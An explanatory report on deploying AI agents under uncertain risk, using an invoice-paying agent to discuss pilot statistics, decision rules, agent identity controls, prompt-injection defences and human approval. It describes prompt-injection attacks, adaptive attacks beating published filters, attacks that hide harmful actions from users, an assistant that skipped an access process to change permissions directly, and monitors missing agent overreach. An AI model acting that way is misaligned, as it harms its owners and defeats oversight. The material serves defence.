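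Li and colleagues also ask how likely the next task is to produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This matters because an owner can often fix or plan for the known kinds. Their method stays valid however often the owner checks the result and decides whether to continue. They tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the next one had less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new kind. Many of these failures may have been minor, but a short pilot could still miss many kinds.

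Attackers are a bigger difficulty, because they may ignore a pilot and arrive only when the agent controls enough money to be worth the effort. The relevant number is therefore how many attacks the agent faced, and an agent that processed 3,000 honest invoices may have faced none. If the invoice firm received six doctored invoices in a three-month pilot and the agent rejected them all, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 39 per cent. (With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and the firm has to solve (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 exactly.) *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that even a much longer test could not limit the harm from an attacker who stays inactive until it is over. Continued monitoring can limit that harm if it comes with the power to withdraw approval.

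Finally, a run may look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If people notice only a share d of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × d). If reviewers catch half the failures, for instance, the limit doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the example. In the competition, more than half of the attacks that made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action also hid it from the user, so a reviewer who read only the agent's replies would have missed most of them. The owner can estimate d by planting errors. If reviewers find 40 of 50 wrong payments planted in the records, d is about 0.8, provided that real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones.

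### What a pilot does establish

A pilot is good at revealing common faults. A fault that affects one task in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 tasks, and the owner can then fix it or decide that the agent is unsuitable. Costs are also easy to measure, because every task adds data. If the agent refers 12 per cent of 3,000 invoices to a clerk, the true share for similar invoices is probably within about one percentage point of that, and the firm can work out how many hours the agent would actually save.

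The owner can also use the pilot to test the controls. Staff can stop the agent mid-task, restore an altered supplier record from a backup, and have clerks take over the queue for a day. They can also plant a suspicious payment to see whether the monitoring raises an alarm. Staff can run these drills without waiting for a rare failure, but the results may not hold at higher volumes, since a clerk who can check 50 alerts a day may be unable to check 500.

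The owner needs more evidence when a failure would cost more. Each month, the invoice firm saves £1,000 and could lose £2,000 to each of two doctored invoices, so the agent pays for itself if fewer than 25 per cent of attacks succeed. Eleven independent test attacks, all unsuccessful, would be enough to support that conclusion at 95 per cent confidence, if they were as good as real attacks and real attacks did not become more frequent. If the firm raised the payment cap to £20,000 and attackers asked for the full amount, the success rate would have to stay below 2.5 per cent, which would take 119 failed test attacks to support. A firm that widens an agent's access in stages therefore needs stronger evidence before each expansion, and the clean record from the previous stage will usually be too short to provide it.

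## Is it better to wait or to deploy within limits?

Even after a pilot with no failures, an organisation cannot confidently estimate how often its agent will fail. It can wait for validated evaluations and standards, deploy the agent fully with all the access and autonomy that would be useful, or deploy it within limits, accepting a smaller benefit so that a failure does less damage. The six cyber agencies recommend limits, but there are serious arguments for the other two options, and limited deployment can be the worst of the three.

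### The case for moving now

An organisation that waits a year to deploy an AI agent loses a year's savings, and its staff keep making mistakes. Fraudsters were sending clerks fake invoices long before AI agents existed. The fair comparison is between the agent's errors and the clerks' errors, so a firm that insists on a flawless agent may accept worse performance from people for years.

Supporters of full deployment can also argue that limits remove much of the benefit. If a clerk must approve every payment, the agent can make payments only as fast as the clerk approves them, and the firm pays for both.

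Delay may be most dangerous for people who defend networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns that attackers use AI to find weaknesses sooner and exploit them faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. AI also lets less skilled attackers do work that used to require a specialist. Defenders could use AI to sort alerts, work out how an attacker could combine minor weaknesses, or respond to several incidents at once. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still encouraged organisations to adopt AI and expected agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders.

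Neither paper supports full deployment, however. The directorate wants organisations to limit autonomous agents to narrow, reversible actions that people have approved in advance, and to extend an agent's autonomy only as assurance improves. Many of the uses it suggests need little autonomy, since a model that sorts alerts for an analyst does not need the power to shut down a server. The need for speed is therefore a better argument for using AI than for letting it act alone. When an attack moves too fast for a person to approve each response, advance approval is a reasonable compromise. An organisation could let its agent disconnect a suspicious laptop, for example, because someone can reconnect it within minutes.

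The evidence for the benefits is also thin. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* illustrates them with invented scenarios, all of them successful. In one, a red team gives a model "relatively broad permissions" so that it can link weaknesses across the whole organisation, although the same paper recommends minimal privileges. An attacker who took over that model would learn the best ways to break in. However, the Australian Signals Directorate tells readers to test AI tools in their own environment before fully deploying them, and not to rely on vendors' claims or demonstrations.

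### The case for waiting

An organisation that waits can still deploy later, but it may be unable to undo the results of deploying now. For example, a hospital cannot recall patient records that its agent has sent to a stranger. If such a failure would be ruinous, missing a year of the agent's savings may be a small loss by comparison.

Dependence can make a deployment hard to reverse even if the agent never fails. The directorate suggests asking vendors how portable their AI is if the customer changes supplier, which outside models and services it relies on, and how the customer could restrict or disable it. On the first day, the invoice firm can switch off its agent and return the queue to the clerks. Two years later, the clerks may have left, nobody may remember why certain suppliers need special treatment, and the firm may have built its procedures around one vendor's software, all without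 anyone deciding to make the change permanent.

Those who wait can also learn from other people's mistakes, and may get a better product at a lower price.

It is hard to know when to stop waiting, because the agencies have given no date for mature standards and even a good test will need regular revision as attackers adapt. An organisation that chooses to wait should therefore write down what would lead it to deploy, such as the publication of NIST's planned controls for agents or two years of loss figures from insurers, though those figures will exist only if other organisations deploy first.

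### Precaution and regret

The organisation can estimate the chance of a serious failure only as a wide range, because a test cannot establish how often attackers will succeed in real use. It therefore cannot calculate a single average result for each option and compare them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose that full deployment would earn a company 1,200 over a year, in thousands of pounds, but a serious failure would cost it 5,000. Limited deployment would earn 480, and the same failure would cost 250. Waiting earns nothing and risks nothing. Let p be the chance of a serious failure during the year, which the company can only place somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent. The expected results are

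full deployment: 1,200 − 5,000p

limited deployment: 480 − 250p

waiting: 0

Full deployment beats limited deployment when 4,750p is less than 720, that is, when p is below about 15 per cent. Full deployment beats waiting when p is below 24 per cent, and limited deployment beats waiting at every value of p. But 15 per cent is well inside the company's range for p, so the comparison does not settle the choice between full and limited deployment.

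One option is to apply the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require anyone proposing an action to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution gives no guidance when doing nothing is also dangerous, as it is for a network defender facing faster attacks.

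A more precise version compares the worst outcomes and picks the least bad. If the failure happens, full deployment leaves the company 3,800 worse off, waiting leaves it where it was, and limited deployment still leaves it 230 better off, so this very cautious rule favours limited deployment over waiting. But the rule ignores probability, so it would reject full deployment even if the chance of failure were one in a million.

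Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also takes account of missed gains. An option's regret is the difference between its result and that of the best option for the true value of p. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this example, the largest regrets occur at the ends of the range. If p is 1 per cent, full deployment is best and earns 1,150 on average. If p is 40 per cent, limited deployment is best and earns 380.

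| Option | Expected result at p = 1% | Expected result at p = 40% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 1,150 | −800 | 0 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Limited deployment | 477.5 | 380 | 672.5 | 0 | 672.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1,150 | 380 | 1,150 |

Limited deployment has the smallest maximum regret. It is never the most profitable choice when p is low, but whatever p turned out to be, the company's profit would be at most about 673 below that of the best choice.

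This conclusion depends on the range of p. If the company could rule out values above about 29 per cent, full deployment would have the smallest maximum regret. A test could therefore change the decision by lowering the upper limit of the range, without measuring p precisely.

Minimax regret can also reverse the ranking of two options when a third is removed. In the table, waiting ranks slightly ahead of full deployment, with a maximum regret of 1,150 against 1,180. If limited deployment were impossible, waiting would be the best option at p = 40 per cent. The largest regret from full deployment would then fall to 800, and full deployment would rank ahead of waiting, even though neither option had changed. This is a good reason to use the rule to check a decision rather than to make it.

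The value of zero assigned to waiting may also be wrong. If attackers are improving, a defender who waits will probably lose more each year. Every loss of 100 from waiting raises the break-even point between full deployment and waiting by two percentage points.

### If the limits fail

All this assumes the limits hold. Suppose the company caps each payment at £2,000 but forgets to cap the number of payments. An attacker who takes over the agent could send 2,500 payments and cause the full £5 million loss.

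If a failure under limited deployment also costs 5,000, the expected result becomes 480 − 5,000p. This is 720 worse than full deployment at every value of p, because the company takes the same risk but earns less. Limited deployment then beats waiting only when p is below 9.6 per cent. Its maximum regret rises to 1,520, compared with 1,150 for waiting and 800 for full deployment.

The rules for choosing also no longer lead to the same option. Minimax regret now favours full deployment, while comparing the worst outcomes favours waiting, so neither rule favours limited deployment.

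Real limits may work on some occasions and fail on others. Let q be the chance that they do not hold when a serious failure occurs. The expected result of limited deployment is then

480 − p × (250 + 4,750q)

If q is below 20 per cent, limited deployment still beats waiting across the company's whole range for p. If q is above about 62 per cent, limited deployment is worse than full deployment across the whole range. The limits therefore do not have to be perfect, but the company needs good evidence that they usually hold, which is easier to get for some safeguards than for others.

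### The value of keeping a choice open

The one-year example leaves out what the company might learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker may learn more in the meantime. For example, a developer who builds in a valley this year cannot restore it, but one who waits can still build next year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

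Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it by comparing two people who both postpone the decision. One will know the facts before deciding, while the other has to decide on averages. If A is the later result of acting and W the later result of not acting, the option value is

E[max(A, W)] − max(E[A], E[W])

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The value is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the same choice as someone who does not.

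Suppose the company's choice covers two years, and full deployment is irreversible because the staff who did the work will leave. The chance of a serious failure is equally likely to be 1 or 40 per cent a year, and the company will find out which after the first year. Full deployment earns 1,150 a year if the risk is low and loses 800 a year if it is high. That averages to a gain of 175 a year, so deploying at once is worth 350 over two years. If the company waits, it earns nothing in the first year and deploys in the second only if the risk is low. Waiting is therefore worth half of 1,150, or 575, on average, which is better than deploying at once.

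If the company learned nothing during the first year, waiting would be worth only 175. The option value is the difference, 400. As Fisher points out, postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker does not learn from the delay. An organisation waiting for standards should therefore ask what it expects to learn over the next year.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the action is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. If full deployment at once brought the company more than 225 extra in the first year, perhaps by winning customers from a slower rival, it would again be better than waiting.

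Waiting is also less attractive when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, but a few wells may be enough. In other cases people can learn without developing, as when biologists study the medicinal value of plants in a forest that is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann think this second kind of case is often more relevant to environmental decisions.

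AI agents involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can study prompt injection in a laboratory whether or not the invoice firm uses an agent. But the firm can hardly find out how its own suppliers write invoices, or how carefully its clerks check the agent's work, without trying the agent on real tasks.

In the two-year example, a limited start would earn about 429 in the first year. If it also revealed the true risk, the company could deploy fully if the risk was low or keep the limits if it was high, and would earn an average of 765 in the second year. The total, about 1,194, is more than twice the value of waiting. Even if the company learned nothing, two years of limited deployment would earn about 858. These totals again assume that the limits work, and a small deployment, such as a pilot, may reveal little about attackers.

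### Advice that nobody can refute

An organisation that deploys within limits has to follow much advice that nobody has shown to work. Some of this effort may be wasted, and the waste may be hard to discover. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary.

Suppose an adviser tells the invoice firm that an agent is secure only if a person approves every payment. The firm could not refute this, because it would need to find an agent that is secure without such approval, and nobody can observe that an agent is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it so far. Even if an agent paid invoices without approval for ten years and caused no loss, the adviser could answer that the attack is still to come. Similarly, Herley used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online retailer for 15 years without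 incident, and that does not refute the advice to choose a stronger one.

By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through such counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for scientific theories. Herley argues that a new attack can show that the existing measures are insufficient and justify another one, but no observation can show that an old measure was unnecessary, so the list of measures tends to grow.

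The more modest claim that a measure improves security is also hard to refute. Finding no difference between people who use the measure and people who do not would not disprove it. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to observe millions of people for several years to detect any benefit. Herley adds that calling the measure a "best practice" makes no testable claim.

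This is a problem for anyone choosing among the 108 recommendations in the joint guidance. If each came with a tested claim, an organisation could compare the sizes of their effects. Without such claims, it has to judge whose assumptions sound more plausible, and experts differ. Herley cites a survey of 231 security specialists who varied greatly in how important they considered common advice for users.

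Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The adviser could say that if a firm receives 100 doctored invoices, clerks who review every payment will stop at least half of the wrong payments the agent requests. The firm can test this by planting such invoices and counting the wrong payments the clerks stop. If they stop fewer than half, the claim is false. Herley's argument implies only that organisations get no feedback on whether untested measures work, not that those measures are useless.

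### How password rules spread and were reversed

Many people have followed unproven security advice whenever they chose a password. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an appendix on password strength that became a basis for corporate rules. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data to support the advice, found none, and was under pressure to finish.

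In an appendix to an early edition of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, NIST admitted that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose under particular rules. As a substitute, it used experiments in which people guessed the next letter of English text, and it described its estimates as a very rough rule of thumb. It estimated that requiring capitals and symbols added six bits of strength, so an attacker would need about 64 times as many guesses. But it also expected people to put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end, where an attacker would look first.

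The rules spread more widely than these warnings. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, says the appendix recommended changing passwords every 90 days, but in the early edition's worked examples, people change them every two or ten years. Forced changes were also much older than the appendix, and administrators had relied on them for over 25 years before anyone tested them on a large scale.

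Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, ran that test on password histories from more than 7,700 old accounts at their university. They asked whether an attacker who knew a user's expired password could work out the next one. An attacker who could make unlimited guesses on a computer succeeded for 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker who had to guess through the login page succeeded for 17 per cent, with fewer than five guesses on average. Forced changes therefore kept some attackers out, but far fewer than their supporters had assumed. Zhang and colleagues could measure this because they tested a specific claim, that changing a password shuts out someone who has the old one.

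NIST rewrote its advice in 2017, about 14 years after Burr's appendix. Services that follow its current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) must not require mixtures of character types or periodic password changes, though they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that breached password databases showed complexity rules helped less than the agency had expected. Someone who would have chosen "password" often just changes it to "Password1!".

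In the meantime, the old rules had taken up a great deal of time and money. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, reports Angela Sasse's finding that staff in many organisations may spend up to 30 minutes a day entering, creating and recovering passwords. Sasse began studying the problem in the 1990s because accountants at the telecoms company BT objected to help-desk costs that were tripling every year.

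The reversal partly answers Herley, since two established measures were eventually dropped because of evidence. But nobody refuted the claim that complex passwords were necessary. Researchers tested narrower claims about guessing, and they needed large collections of real passwords to do it. No comparable records of attacks and losses exist yet for AI agents. An organisation that turns interim guidance into internal rules can at least keep the agencies' warnings beside the rules, so that in a few years its staff know which ones were guesses.

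### When a measure needs less proof

One reply to Herley is that an organisation cannot wait for proof of everything, and that a measure is worth taking on thin evidence if it needs little money or effort and is easy to drop later. Herley accepts part of this. Waste matters less when most of the expense or effort comes once, at the start, and more when it recurs, especially when it takes up people's time. By this reasoning, the invoice firm needs little proof before it gives its bank a list of approved accounts, which takes an afternoon to set up and some work when a supplier changes. It needs much more proof before it asks a clerk to review every payment for years.

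Security measures that each take little time can take a lot of time together. Typing a password takes seconds, but people do it many times a day. If each of the 108 recommendations in the joint guidance took half an hour a week, together they would take 54 hours a week, more than one person's full-time job. A measure that is easy to remove may also stay for years because nobody wants to be blamed if an attack follows. A firm can reduce this problem by setting a review date when it adopts a measure and writing down what result would lead it to drop the measure.

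A firm needs more evidence that a security measure works if it plans to relax another limit because of that measure. For example, if a filter for hidden instructions doesn't work, the firm wastes only the subscription fee, unless it has raised the agent's payment cap because it trusted the filter. In that case, a hidden instruction that gets past the filter could also lead the agent to make a larger payment than the old cap allowed.

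## Which safeguards are worth adopting before they are validated?

A safeguard needs less proof before adoption if it still works when the agent misbehaves. A bank can refuse payments to unknown accounts regardless of what the agent has read, while a filter has to recognise each hidden instruction. The invoice firm can therefore predict its fraud losses better with the bank's rule than with a filter.

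Safety training and filters lower the share of attacks that fool the agent, but nobody can yet measure that share reliably. Payment caps and backups lower the loss when an attack fools it, and the firm can set up and check these safeguards itself. Human approval also lowers the loss, but only while the reviewers stay attentive.

Other researchers sort safeguards differently. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, place them along the agent's workflow, from checks on what it reads to checks on its plans and actions. This helps an engineer decide where to install a safeguard, but a permission check and a language model that looks for suspicious requests can sit at the same point, and clever wording can fool only the language model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, separate defences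 in the model, the user and the surrounding system. They count filters as part of the system, although they acknowledge that many rely on AI and cannot guarantee protection. For an organisation deciding what to trust, such filters belong with the model.

### Controls outside the model

The software that carries out a model's requests can first check each one against a fixed rule. Permissions, spending caps and network allowlists (lists of the addresses an agent may contact) all work this way. Isolation keeps the agent on a machine from which it cannot reach other systems. Logs and backups help people discover and repair a wrong action, but do not stop it.

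Agents also need credentials, such as secret keys, to use other systems. A permanent key is quick to set up. But according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Shortening a key's lifetime from a year to 15 minutes cuts the maximum time a thief has to use a stolen copy by a factor of about 35,000.

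The firm can also keep the key away from the agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes a proxy, a separate program that adds the key to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees it and cannot leak it. Thakker warns that a proxy fails if it adds the key to any request the agent makes, because an attacker then needs only to control the requests. Short-lived keys have a similar weakness if the firm stores a "refresh token", which can obtain new keys, next to them. Neither measure prevents an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. If the invoice agent may pay any account, an attacker who controls it can do the same with a valid key.

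Other controls in this group usually fail because of a gap in the rule. An agent allowed to contact only one outside website can still send it a customer's details, for example in the web address it requests. A backup is useless if the agent can delete it along with the original.

Controls can also go out of date. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, warns in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* about credentials that outlive their agents. It also describes "identity drift", in which an agent becomes more capable while its permissions stay the same. A folder of old scripts may be harmless if an agent can only read text, but not if its successor can run them. NIST adds that even an agent with strict limits may gain more access by finding a software flaw or a forgotten credential. Controls outside the model can therefore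 contain a badly behaved agent only if they have no gaps it can find.

Logs need protection from the agent too. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the system receiving a request should keep the record, and that investigators should treat the agent's own account as only a claim. Firms must also keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it.

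The loss in usefulness is easy to estimate. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and 40 come from suppliers who are new or have changed banks. If the agent can pay only approved accounts, a clerk has to handle those 40. At 15 minutes each, this takes ten hours a month.

Isolation can make an agent more useful because people need to supervise it less closely. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running its coding agent in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. This figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

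### NIST's ten tenets for agent identity

A company can restrict an agent only if its systems can tell the agent apart from the people it works for. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which NIST published in October 2026, lists ten tenets for systems that do this. According to Biometric Update, more than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper helped shape the tenets.

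Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, which an investigator can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable by the organisation. People are involved in higher-stakes actions. The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST also wants organisations to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.

Unlike conventional software, whose actions a programmer decides in advance, an AI agent relies on a model to choose actions as it works, partly based on text from strangers. If the same model also decided whether an action was allowed, one instruction hidden in that text could corrupt both decisions. A separate policy program avoids this by applying fixed rules to the agent's identity, the requested action and the target to allow or refuse each request. The same request under the same conditions always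 gets the same answer, regardless of what the model has read.

This separation is useful even without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request process and tried to change the permissions directly. Such an attempt can do harm only if the other system accepts it.

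When an agent works for several people, its permissions also need to depend on whom it is acting for. Thakker recommends that a request made for one person carry both that person's identity and the agent's, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If the invoice agent may pay up to £2,000 but a junior clerk may approve only £500, the clerk could use the agent to pay no more than £500. This prevents the "confused deputy" problem described above. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting every customer's support tickets, would act under its own identity alone.

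NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project. Consumer services are particularly hard because a company may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. Standards bodies are still working on ways to pass limited authority down a chain of agents without widening it.

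These gaps are a poor reason to delay the basic measures. NIST says organisations can already issue temporary credentials that work only for a particular service and a narrow set of actions. The invoice firm can stop its agent from using a clerk's account without waiting for a new standard.

Identity controls cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. If an approved supplier sends a false invoice that matches a real purchase order, the agent may pay it without breaking any rule. The controls will record which agent made the payment and on whose behalf, but they will not prevent the loss.

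### Safeguards that depend on a model

Developers can instruct a model to ignore commands in outside material, or train it on examples of attacks. They can also add a filter that looks for malicious text, or a second model that checks each action before it happens. All of these work only if the model or filter correctly judges material that an attacker may have written.

They can greatly reduce the success of fixed attacks, as the short instruction added to Beam did in the test described above. Attackers who know about the defence can do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including filters and special training. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

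Filters still have some value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker has to deceive both the agent and the filter. That may be enough to stop someone who sends the same message to thousands of firms, but probably not someone who keeps adjusting an attack on a single firm.

A second model also makes ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an automatic check on the actions of its coding agent. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Such a check is valuable where nobody would otherwise review the agent's actions, but it is weak protection where a single missed action could delete the company's database.

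False alarms are another drawback. Suppose two of the firm's 1,000 monthly invoices are doctored, and a filter catches 90 per cent of doctored invoices while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The clerks would see about ten false alarms a month and fewer than two real ones, which they can handle. At 100,000 invoices a month with the same proportion of fraud, they would see about 1,000 false alarms. The firm might then loosen the filter and miss more attacks.

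### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Designers can assume that outside text may fool the model and then restrict what the agent can do after reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs. The table shows what each design gives up.

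| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do | Work it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | Influence the choice by controlling the request | Anything not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside material | Alter the content of a step, such as the text of an email | Changing the plan because of what it reads |
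| Map-reduce | A separate model without powerful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Corrupt the answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that need free text from the documents |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles placeholders, while a model without tools reads the text | Corrupt the value behind a placeholder | Letting the text determine what to do next |
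| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and other software runs it on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data in the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step | Replies that depend on the exact request |

In one of their examples, an agent has to find files containing invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, one malicious file could instruct the agent to send other files to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still trick the model into labeling it an invoice, so the agent sends it to the accounts department, but the attacker could have achieved that by sending a real invoice.

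The invoice firm has to go further, because its agent needs an amount and an account number as well as a yes or no. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains the steps. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

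The firm could write a policy requiring the account number for any payment to come from the firm's supplier file. If a doctored email caused the second model to return a stranger's account number, the number's label would show that it came from the email, and the interpreter would block the payment. Separating the two models would not be enough alone, because the attacker could still change the account number in an otherwise correct payment request.

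CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result as eliminating nearly all of the benchmark's prompt-injection attacks. Losing seven percentage points is acceptable for an agent that handles money. But the protection depends on policies that somebody has to write and keep up to date. A policy about account numbers, for example, would not stop a supplier from inflating an amount.

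CaMeL also checks each action as the program reaches it, so it may stop a program halfway through, after earlier steps have taken effect. If the agent has marked an invoice as paid before the interpreter refuses the payment, somebody has to correct the record. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it starts, which could catch some of these problems.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, the rule allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of the following in one session: exposure to untrusted material, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. The original invoice agent has all three, so the firm would have to redesign it or have a person supervise it.

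Meta offered this as a rule for designers and did not measure how many attacks it prevents. An agent with only two of the three can still do damage. If it reads strangers' messages and can post on the firm's public website, it could publish something defamatory without seeing any private data. The firm can also break the rule by accident by splitting a job between two agents. If one agent reads the email and passes a free-text summary to another that makes payments, the summary may include the attacker's instruction. Passing only an invoice number and an amount, and checking both, removes most of that risk.

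These designs suit predictable work. Most invoices need the same few steps, so the firm loses little by fixing those steps in advance. But a programming agent often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six designs, the dual LLM, to their software engineering case. An organisation that needs that much flexibility will have to depend more on isolation and on people.

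### When human approval works

Human approval can stop any wrong action, including kinds nobody foresaw, if the person notices the problem. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. This does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A company could check how carefully users read requests by planting bad ones, for example in a pilot.

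NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Criminals who have stolen a password already exploit this habit by sending the owner repeated login requests until the owner accepts one. An agent could accidentally wear down its user in the same way.

Mistakes are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. These rates may not apply to checking invoices, which is a different task, but doctored invoices are even rarer, at two in 1,000 in the firm's case.

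The firm can improve the clerk's chance of catching fraud by asking for approval less often. Checking 1,000 payments a month for three minutes each would take a clerk 50 hours. If fixed rules sent the clerk only payments with changed bank details or an amount that differed from the purchase order, the clerk might receive 20, including both doctored invoices. One in ten of the payments checked would be fraudulent, instead of one in 500. The clerk could spend 15 minutes on each, enough to telephone the supplier on a number already on file, and finish in five hours.

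The person approving an action must also be able to understand it. "Pay Harlow Ltd £1,840" looks reasonable if the screen doesn't show that Harlow's account number changed yesterday. The screen should take its details from the payment request itself, because a manipulated agent may write a misleading summary. Some requests are hard to judge even when the screen shows everything. Few managers could find one dangerous line in a 900-line software change, so automatic tests and a specialist's review would be more useful than the manager's approval.

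The approval itself needs protection. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that each approval cover one exact request and expire if unused. For a risky action, the person should have to do something the agent cannot, such as tap a physical security key. Otherwise, an agent that controls the user's screen might click "approve" itself.

Approval therefore suits actions that are rare, serious and easy to understand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give resetting systems and deleting critical records as examples. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Requiring approval for every file an agent opens would use up the attention reviewers need for these cases.

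### Sorting actions by how well people can undo them

A company can decide which actions should require approval by asking how it could recover from a mistake. The answer depends on the action and on how soon someone notices the error. If backups go back 30 days but the company checks its supplier records only every three months, it may discover an error after the last correct copy is gone, which makes the change irreversible in practice.

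| The agent's action | What the firm can undo | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a draft | All of it | Limits on what the agent can read |
| Changes a supplier record | All of it, if a correct copy exists and no payment has followed | Backup outside the agent's reach, and an alert |
| Requests a payment that the firm holds for a day | All of it, until release | The delay, with someone checking |
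| Sends a payment | Perhaps some of it, with the receiving bank's help | Approved accounts, and caps on amount and number |
| Reveals a password or key | Future access, but not what a thief has already done | Short-lived credentials and quick replacement |
| Sends a message | None of it, although the firm can send a correction | Approved recipients, or drafts that a person sends |
| Leaks a customer's medical record | None of it | No access to the record, or no way to send it out |

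An agent that reads private records and can also contact outsiders could cause an irreversible leak, even though reading itself changes nothing. The firm should therefore classify combinations of permissions as well as individual actions.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse when they affect more records. Staff can correct one wrong address in a minute, but correcting 10,000 might take them weeks, and some letters would go out in the meantime. Limiting how many records the agent can change in an hour keeps such mistakes small enough to reverse.

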